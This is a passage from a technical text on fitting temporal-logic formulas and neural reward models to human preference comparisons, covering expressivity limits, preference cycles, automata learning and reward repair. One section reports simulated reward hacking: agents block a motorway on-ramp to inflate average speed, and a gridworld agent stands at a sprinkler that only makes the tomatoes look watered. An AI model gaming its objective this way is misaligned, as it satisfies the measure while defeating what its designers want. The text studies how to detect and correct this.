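Checking every ranking is practical only for small sets of trajectories, so Karagulle and colleagues instead use a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) to search for weights that give every trajectory a score of exactly 1. A different predicate and moment must determine each score, and all other weighted margins must be clearly away from 1. If such weights exist, slightly changing one weight changes one trajectory's score without affecting the others, so any ranking is possible.

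Drives b and c pass this test. With both weights at 1, each drive scores 1. The second margin determines b's score, and the first determines c's. Raising $w_2$ to 1.1 increases b's score to 1.1 and leaves c's at 1. If drive a is added to the set, the test must fail, because a different margin would have to determine each of the three scores and the template has only two margins.

Passing the test proves that the formula is rank-realizable on the set, but failing is inconclusive, because the weights might still reach every ranking in a way that doesn't meet the test's conditions. Running the fitting procedure on each ranking would settle the question, but twelve trajectories have about 479 million rankings. A formula without "not" can sometimes be ruled out more quickly. If one trajectory's margins are all at least as large as another's, no weights can rank the first below the second, so the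 formula isn't rank-realizable on that set.

The robot navigation formula fails the test on the twelve similar trajectories from an earlier section, yet it has a rank-capacity of at least 45. Karagulle and colleagues found this number by letting the solver choose the trajectories as well as the weights. The largest set for which it returned an answer within an hour had 45 trajectories, so the true capacity may be higher.

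The two results are compatible because capacity requires only one suitable set of trajectories. The solver can choose 45 that differ in convenient ways. They needn't obey the robot's dynamics, so the robot may be unable to follow some of them. A high capacity is therefore poor evidence that a formula can capture someone's preferences among realistic trajectories, which are often similar.

Once a designer has a person's answers, it is easier to check just whether any weights fit them. The MILP that fits the weights determines this if it finishes. The rank-realizability test is more useful before anyone has answered, to check that the template doesn't rule out some preferences.

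### Equivalent rules with different capacities

Logically, "P or P" means the same as "P", but the two can allow different rankings. If P is the two-clause template, "P or P" has two copies of each clause, each with its own weights:

$$\max\big(\min(w_3 x,\, w_4 y),\ \min(w_5 x,\, w_6 y)\big).$$

With both weights on "or" set to 1, the longer formula can produce all 24 rankings of the four trajectories in the example. Weights of 4.8, 0.2, 0.25 and 5.6 give them scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, which puts trajectories 1 and 4 ahead of 2 and 3. No ratio in the table above does this. Each trajectory's score depends on a different weight, so the designer can adjust each score separately. "P and P" doesn't help, because a minimum of minima is still a minimum.

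Karagulle and colleagues compared several equivalent versions of "always ($x \ge 0$ or $y \ge 0$)". With a time window from 0 to 3, the original has a capacity of at least 6. Joining it to a copy of itself with either "and" or "or" raises this lower bound to 12, and four copies raise it to 24. Without "always", joining copies with "and" raises the bound from 2 to 4, but joining them with "or" doesn't raise it. They don't have a general rule for when repetition helps. Two engineers could therefore write the same traffic law in slightly different ways and, without noticing, produce formulas that can fit different preferences.

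Repeating the template also lets the formula satisfy both comparisons from the start of this section. With weights of 0.1 and 1 in one copy, and 1 and 0.1 in the other, b and c each score 0.9, while a scores only 0.4. But the formula still doesn't measure the total, so the drive with 8 metres to spare on both sides scores 0.8 and still ranks below b. A template can fit every recorded answer and remain misspecified. A better fit also may not carry over to new data. The reduced Formula 1 formula, for example, ordered 90% of training pairs correctly but only 65% of new ones.

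### What a sum of step rewards cannot express

The most common neural reward model also cannot represent some preferences. Suppose a road has two lanes and the recorded state contains only the car's current lane. A passenger doesn't mind which lane the car uses, but dislikes changing lanes. Over two steps, they prefer left–left to left–right, and right–right to right–left.

A memoryless model adds up a separate reward for each step. The passenger's preference for left–left over left–right implies that left earns more than right at the second step, but their preference for right–right over right–left implies that right earns more. So no step rewards fit both answers, however large the network is. Temporal logic can express the preference as "always left, or always right".

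In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task in an environment with finitely many states: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. They proved that each can define tasks that no step reward can express. In one example, an agent on a grid may move in any direction but must always move in the same one. In another, the agent has two actions and must use each in exactly one of two states. Any step reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to use the same action in both states.

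Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, rewards could not express some of the sets. The share that rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies in a set became more different from one another. Because the sets were random, the results don't show how often people want something that rewards can't express.

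Abel and colleagues use a linear program that either finds a suitable step reward or proves that none exists. It runs in polynomial time, but it needs a complete description of the environment and the task, which nobody has for a real road.

A sum can still imitate some temporal rules, as with the steep penalty for speeding mentioned earlier. If the margin at step $t$ is $m_t$, a step reward of $-e^{-\beta m_t}$ with a large $\beta$ makes the smallest margin dominate the total. For the speed limit of 30 km/h, with $\beta = 1$, car A (never above 28) scores about −0.3 and car B (34 at the last step) about −55. But the lane example needs a reward that depends on earlier steps, and networks with memory can provide one.

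### Comparing logic with other objectives

Temporal logic and rewards given at each step can each express some objectives that the other can't. Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). For every pair, they asked whether one could produce, in any finite environment, every ordering of policies that the other could.

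In this comparison, LTL ranks policies by their probability of satisfying a formula. If the policies and the environment are deterministic, this probability is either 0 or 1, so LTL can't put three policies in a strict order. Discounted step rewards, which give later rewards less weight, can produce such an order.

LTL has an advantage when any chance of failure matters. Suppose an agent runs forever and must never press a button. If it never presses the button, it satisfies the formula with probability 1. If it has the same small chance of pressing the button at each step, it will almost certainly press it eventually, so the probability of satisfying the formula falls to 0. A discounted sum of rewards, including one from a reward machine, changes gradually as that chance rises from zero, so it can't reproduce this jump. Rewards averaged over an endless run can, but they ignore differences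 that occur only at the start.

Subramani and colleagues treat STL as equivalent to LTL in their setting. That is correct about which trajectories satisfy a formula, but it leaves out robustness. Under the weights fitted in an earlier section, cars A, C and B score 1, 0.4 and −4, so all three are strictly ranked. LTL's inability to rank three policies therefore doesn't apply to weighted STL, and the comparison doesn't show whether weighted STL or a neural reward model is more expressive.

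Temporal logic and neural reward models share a limit. Robustness and a neural reward both map a trajectory to a number, and a standard agent maximises the average of that number. No function of this kind can express "succeed in at least half of all runs, and don't care about anything beyond that", because a higher score for success always makes more success better. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* also examines tasks that require trade-offs between several objectives, tasks that depend on attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as always being able to return to the start. A formula over the recorded positions can't check this, because the record doesn't show which other routes were open.

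Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive objectives are too hard to optimise in practice. An unrestricted score for trajectories avoids most misspecification, but someone still has to learn it from a limited number of comparisons and find trajectories that score well.

### Preferences that no score fits

Suppose three passengers rank three drives as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No score can match all three majority preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can fit a set of preferences if and only if they are transitive, meaning that they contain no such cycles. This holds for both formulas and networks.

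Each passenger supplies three comparisons, and a formula can satisfy at most five of the nine. If its weights allow, it satisfies five by adopting one passenger's ranking, but the data give no reason to choose that passenger over the others. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three drives the same score, so it predicts that either drive in a pair has a 50% chance of being preferred. This tie is less arbitrary, but it hides the two-thirds majority on each pair.

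A tie also misrepresents someone who finds two drives incomparable, perhaps because one is smoother and the other gets them to work on time. If they thought the drives were equally good, they would prefer either one once it was made slightly smoother, but someone who can't compare the drives may still be unable to choose after that change. Christiano and colleagues left such pairs out of the training data, but a reward model trained this way still scores both options.

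*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the avoidable loss of a neural reward model into two parts. The first arises because the network's internal representation discards some differences between options, much as a formula loses information when a predicate is missing. The second comes from preference cycles among the options the network can still tell apart.

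In one example, annotators prefer the first of three texts to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each with probability two-thirds. A representation that can't distinguish the first text from the third has to predict 50% for that pair. A richer representation distinguishes all three, but then has to fit the whole cycle. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate level of detail often gave the lowest loss. Limits on the training data or the fitting procedure probably explain why more detail didn't help, since a model can always ignore the extra detail and do just as well.

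Some neural models avoid the problem by scoring pairs instead of single options. The preference model in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* represents each option as a vector and computes the preference from two vectors together. In two dimensions, one such rule is

$$s(A, B) = x_A y_B - y_A x_B,$$

which changes sign when A and B swap places. Three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, then form a cycle in which each beats the next by 0.87. A planner can't simply maximise such a model, because in a cycle no option is best.

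Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, measured how much is lost by giving each option a single score, using 15,001 votes between pairs of 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The votes contained more cyclic disagreement than chance would explain (p = 0.008), so no single score per model accounts for them. But the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and part of that was noise. The votes also pooled many people and prompts. Cycles seem to be a minor problem in this data, though no similar measurement exists for driving.

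### When the choice model is wrong

Even when a score can represent the true preference perfectly, the learned score can be wrong if the assumption about how people choose is wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a near-even split implies a small difference in value. Xing points out that people may also split evenly because an important difference is hard to notice. For example, two drives may look alike in a short clip even though the car passes much closer to a cyclist in one of them.

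Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, because A's advantage is hard to see. B's advantage over C is obvious, so 88% choose B. The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks B above A, because B beats C by a much wider margin than A does. Collecting more of the same comparisons doesn't change the result, and the error affects any score fitted in this way, including weighted robustness.

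Counting satisfied comparisons gives the right answer in this case. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the order A, B, C agrees with 208 answers, and B, A, C agrees with 188. A formula fitted by counting would rank A first if its weights can produce that order. The advantage comes from the fitting method, not the logic, so a designer could also rank the three drives by counting and train a network on that ranking. Counting does not help when a difference is so well hidden that most people choose the worse drive.

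## How can a formula that does not fit be repaired?

Suppose a template with its best weights correctly predicts 48 of a passenger's 60 comparisons. The other 12 may be mistakes by the passenger, or the template may be unable to express what the passenger wants. The designer needs to know which, because changing the formula to fit mistakes will make its predictions worse, and collecting more answers won't help if the template can't express the preference.

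### Is the fault in the formula or in the answers?

The easiest test is to ask some questions twice. If the passenger repeats 27 of 30 answers, the calculation used for the driving study implies that each answer reflects their real taste about 95% of the time. Slips then explain about 3 of the 12 errors. With only 30 repeats, the true rate of agreement could be 80% instead of 90%, but slips would still explain only about 7 of the errors. The test misses mistakes that the passenger repeats. For example, if the clips hide how close the car passes to a cyclist, the passenger will probably give the same wrong answer twice.

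Held-out comparisons help to distinguish a poor template from an overfitted formula. A formula that orders 95% of the training pairs correctly but only 65% of new ones probably has too many weights for its data, and extra clauses would make that worse. If the formula does badly on both sets, the answers are consistent, and the solver has finished its search, the template is probably the problem. The designer can then train a small network on the same margins. If the network predicts new pairs better than the formula does, the margins contain the information and the formula combines them wrongly. If the network improves only when it is also given the cars' positions, a predicate is missing. A network trained on a few dozen comparisons can easily fail, so a poor result from it is weak evidence.

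Errors from a poor template also tend to share a feature. Suppose 9 of the 12 errors are among the 15 pairs in which a car overtakes a cyclist. If errors fell at random, we would expect about 3 there, and 9 or more would occur about once in 19,000 times. Even if the designer searched through a hundred possible features, chance would produce a cluster like this less than 1% of the time. Slips also cluster, but on pairs that are hard to tell apart, so the designer should check that the cyclist pairs aren't simply the difficult ones.

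A small set of answers that no weights can satisfy together is even better evidence that the template does not fit. For example, drives a, b and c in the previous section had margins of (4, 4), (9, 1) and (1, 9) metres, and the passenger preferred both b and c to a. No weights can satisfy both preferences. A solver can search for the smallest conflicting set, and the designer can ask just those questions again. If the passenger stands by both answers, the template is wrong for this passenger, even if it works well elsewhere.

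### Adding or repeating clauses

For those three drives, two copies of the template joined with "or" are enough, as in the previous section. With weights of 1 and 9 in one copy and 9 and 1 in the other, the score is

$$\max\big(\min(x, 9y),\ \min(9x, y)\big),$$

which gives 4 to a and 9 to both b and c. But the drive with 8 metres to spare on each side scores only 8, so it still ranks below b.

A third copy fixes that, because a total is itself a maximum of minima. For positive margins,

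$$x + y = \max_{0<\lambda<1}\ \min\Big(\frac{x}{\lambda},\ \frac{y}{1-\lambda}\Big).$$

The total $x+y$ is a weighted average of the two terms in the bracket, with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, so the smaller term can't exceed it. Both terms equal the total when $\lambda$ is $x$'s share of it. Each value of $\lambda$ corresponds to one copy of the template, with weights $1/\lambda$ and $1/(1-\lambda)$. Copies for 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give a, b, c and the 8-metre drive scores of 8, 10, 10 and 16, which are their totals. When $x$'s share lies between those values, the score is lower than the total. For example, a drive with margins of 5 and 9 scores 10 instead of 14, so it ties with b. More copies narrow the gap, but a total over fifty time steps would need far more copies than anyone could fit or read.

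Repetition with positive weights doesn't change which trajectories satisfy the rule, so the guarantee on violations still holds. The formula becomes harder to read, because one copy has weights of 1.1 and 10, another has 10 and 1.1, and neither describes what the passenger wants. Learning the extra weights also takes more comparisons.

When a predicate is missing, the designer has to add a clause, which can change the rule itself. Suppose the designer joins "always at least 1.5 metres from a cyclist" to a speed limit with "and", and every weight is 1. A car that obeys the limit but passes a cyclist at 1 metre now scores −0.5. It ranks below a car that leaves plenty of room but exceeds the limit by 0.2 km/h, which scores −0.2. This problem doesn't arise if the threshold is so loose that every realistic car meets it, as with the limits on acceleration and jerk in the driving simulator study.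 Joining the clause with "or" would be worse, because a speeding car could then get a positive score by leaving room for cyclists.

### Learning the structure

If the designer can't guess what is missing, a program can try to learn the whole structure. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) presents a way to learn a preference automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads a trajectory one event at a time. Each state has a rank, and the automaton compares two trajectories by the ranks of the states where they end. Some ranks may have no order between them, so the automaton, unlike a single score, can distinguish trajectories that are incomparable from those that are equally good.

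One example is a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then at least one other kind. The worst outcomes are pollinating no flowers, only daisies or only orchids. Pollinating only tulips and pollinating two kinds starting with daisies or orchids both rank in between, and the supervisor finds these two outcomes incomparable.

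The learning algorithm first groups the trajectories that the person called equally good and ranks the groups by the recorded preferences. It then builds a tree of all the recorded event sequences and merges its states, rejecting any merger that would give one state two ranks. In a small worked example, merging reduces 15 states to four.

Rahmani and Fu prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any automaton with at most $k$ states fits a given set of comparisons. Their proof starts from an older hard problem, finding a small automaton that accepts a list of good sequences and rejects a list of bad ones. They convert that problem into theirs by declaring all the good sequences equal, all the bad ones equal, and every good one better than every bad one. The merging algorithm nevertheless runs in polynomial time, and it finds the smallest correct automaton if the data cover every transition,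 separate every pair of states, include a trajectory that ends in each state, and imply every preference and tie among the recorded trajectories.

This takes a lot of data. Rahmani and Fu generated random sequences for the bee and compared each with a third or half of the others, making no errors in the comparisons. The table shows how often the algorithm recovered the true automaton in ten attempts.

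| Sequences | Each compared with a third | Each compared with a half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

Learning a preference with three kinds of event and four outcomes takes at least 10,000 comparisons if each of 200 sequences is compared with half of the others. The first driving study trained on 35 comparisons per person. The grouping step also treats "equally good" as transitive, so one mistaken tie between a best and a worst outcome would merge their groups.

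A small automaton is easy to understand, but it takes events as input rather than measurements. If "hard braking" is one event, the automaton can't distinguish braking at 5 m/s² from braking at 9 m/s². It also has no built-in rule, so if every trajectory in the data is lawful, the comparisons don't determine how it ranks violations.

REMAP, the algorithm in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023), chooses its own queries. It requests comparisons and also submits complete automata to a teacher. The teacher either accepts the automaton or returns a trajectory to which the automaton assigns the wrong value, along with the correct value. For an automaton with $n$ states and $V$ possible values, REMAP needs at most $n + V - 1$ of these checks, and the number of comparisons grows polynomially. With exact checks, it recovered the correct automaton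 every time on 14 simulated tasks.

No person can check an automaton against every possible trajectory, so the teacher may test it on a random sample instead. An automaton with five states and three values needs at most seven of these checks. For 10% error and 95% confidence, they require up to about 400 sampled trajectories by the paper's formula. REMAP also assumes that the ranking is complete and consistent, so it excludes outcomes that the teacher cannot rank against each other.

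In these automata, the final state alone determines a trajectory's value, so ranking trajectories by their number of hard brakings requires a separate state for each count. *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) introduced QUINTIC, which can instead add up values from every step. If each hard braking has a value of −1, trajectories with fewer hard brakings rank higher. QUINTIC can also learn discounted sums and products.

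Learning is harder when the score is a sum. If trajectory A beats B, and still beats it after each gains one more step, the two comparisons don't show which of the added steps was worth more. QUINTIC sometimes has to guess which steps have equal value and backtrack when a guess fails. It learned all 25 target automata, but on average it used at least as many comparisons as REMAP, and it needed more solver time on all but the simplest targets. The designer must also specify in advance whether the score is a sum, a product or something else, and a wrong choice introduces a new misspecification.

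### Adding a learned correction

Relearning everything is wasteful if the original score is mostly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep a hand-written reward and train a network $g$ to correct it:

$$R(A) = R_{\text{given}}(A) + g(A).$$

Their given rewards aren't temporal formulas, though a designer could put one in the same place. In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward. It then collects comparisons between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. It sorts the comparisons into those that the original reward ranks correctly, $D^+$, and those that it ranks wrongly, $D^-$, and fits $g$ by minimising

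$$L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(A)^2 + g(B)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\text{preferred})^2.$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second discourages changes where the given reward already matches the person's preference. The third discourages raising the preferred trajectory's score, so $g$ mostly lowers the score of the other trajectory. This is suited to cases where the given reward scores some bad behaviour too highly.

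They tested the method on four simulated tasks, with noisy comparisons generated from a hidden true reward. In the traffic task, a reward for average speed led autonomous cars to block a motorway's on-ramp, which kept other cars out and let traffic on the motorway move fast. In a gridworld task, the agent was supposed to water tomatoes, but the given reward was also high when it stood at a sprinkler that made the tomatoes look watered. The other two tasks were setting pandemic lockdowns and choosing insulin doses.

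After two rounds, the repaired reward produced better policies than every alternative on three tasks, and on the traffic task it matched a network trained from scratch. In a larger test with nine runs per task, it was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round on all tasks except traffic. No alternative was ever significantly better after the comparisons began. The saving is only relative, because one round still took 361 comparisons each for the gridworld and traffic tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic, so two rounds took between 722 and 12,482.

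Some alternatives failed in the gridworld. One was a residual reward model, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2025 and used successfully on robot tasks. It learns the same kind of correction with the ordinary loss, from trajectories of the current policy. That policy always headed for the sprinkler, so the correction raised the reward for tomatoes on the way there, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. After 1,800 comparisons, the network trained from scratch had learned to reward every step on a tomato square, so the agent stayed on one. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, which a temporal formula could have expressed directly.

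The method needs an informative starting point. It didn't reach near-optimal performance in the gridworld when the given reward was a randomly initialised network. It also performed worse when the answers were much noisier. On the insulin task, policies eventually got worse when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained them on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair.

With a temporal formula as the given reward, adding $g$ would destroy the guarantee on violations. Car A from the street example has a robustness of 1, and car B, which broke the speed limit, has −4. If $g$ adds 6 to B's score and nothing to A's, B ranks first. A cap on the size of $g$ doesn't help, because a lawful car can score 0.1 and an unlawful one −0.1. Multiplication would keep the guarantee:

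$$R(A) = r(A)\, e^{g(A)},$$

where $r(A)$ is the robustness. The factor $e^{g(A)}$ is always positive, so it can't change the sign, but unlike a weight it can differ freely from one trajectory to the next. A factor of 2 for drive a and 10 for drives b and c turns their robustness values of 4, 1 and 1 into their totals of 8, 10 and 10. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't test this version. Either way, nobody can explain a score without explaining the network, so most of the readability is gone.

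### Keeping the rule and replacing the ranking

Once a network can reorder all the lawful trajectories, the formula's margins add little to the ranking. The designer can drop them and keep only the verdict, which turns the rule into the filter suggested for the driving study:

$$R(A) = \begin{cases} h(A) & \text{if } A \text{ satisfies the rule,} \\ h(A) - 1 & \text{if it doesn't,} \end{cases}$$

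where $h$ is a network whose output lies strictly between 0 and 1. Every lawful trajectory then scores above zero and every violation below, and the network is free to rank the lawful ones by totals or counts.

The network's training data should exclude comparisons between a lawful trajectory and a violation, because the rule already ranks them. Otherwise, a person who likes rolling stops would teach $h$ to favour cars that barely stop. The formula also gives the same verdict whether a car stays 10 km/h or 0.01 km/h below the speed limit, so a planner may drive right at the limit. Requiring a robustness of at least 1 would restore a buffer.

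This combination keeps the full guarantee but loses the template's other advantages. People can read the rule but not the network's ranking. The network starts without the template's assumptions, so it may need more comparisons, and a planner can still exploit its errors among trajectories that satisfy the rule. Exact planning also becomes harder because the solver has to handle the network as well as the rule.

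Logic can also supply the comparisons. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, use a hand-written automaton to label pairs of trajectories and train a reward model on the labels. Their simplest labelling rule gives each trajectory the score

$$w_s N - w_d\, d,$$

where $N$ is the number of subgoals completed in the right order, $d$ is the distance to the next one, and $w_s$ is much larger than $w_d$. In a task where the agent has to fetch a key and then open a chest, an agent that has the key beats one that is still standing next to it. Only the order of the scores matters, so nobody has to choose a numerical reward for each subgoal. The reward model also receives the automaton's current state, so its rewards can depend on what the agent has already done.

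Alinejad and colleagues report that their method produced better policies than rewards taken directly from an automaton did, on simulated tasks including crafting tools and running a warehouse. They also prove that the resulting policy is nearly optimal if learned and true returns are close on most trajectories. Correct rankings alone can't ensure this, since doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

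RLAF needs no human comparisons, but it can't repair a formula that misrepresents someone's taste, because its labels have the same omissions as the formula. It also gives up the guarantee, since a network trained on the labels can still rank a violation first. A designer could first use these labels to teach a network the task, then use human comparisons to teach it the person's taste, with the rule as a filter. Alinejad and colleagues collected no human comparisons, so their experiments don't show how many this would save.
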